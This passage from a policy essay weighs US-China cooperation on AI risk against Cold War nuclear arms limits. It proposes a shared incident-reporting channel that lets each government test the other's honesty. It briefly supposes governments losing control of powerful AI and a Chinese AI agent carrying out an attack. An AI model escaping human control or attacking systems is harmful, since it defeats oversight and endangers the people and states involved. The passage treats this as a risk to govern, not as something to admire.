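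The opposite view is that both countries would lose if either lost control of a powerful AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while each still wanted to win the Cold War. But they could count many of each other's missiles from space, and neither expected one generation of missiles to design the next, as AI might. A shared interest in avoiding disaster also doesn't help much unless both governments think the disaster is likely, and Trump's remarks suggest that he doesn't.

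The incident channel could help change that. If each government reported accidents promptly, both would learn more about the danger. Each could also check the other's reports against incidents it had already discovered itself, to test whether the other was honest. If China failed to report an attack by a Chinese AI agent that American investigators had already traced, the US would have good reason to distrust China's count of its own chips.
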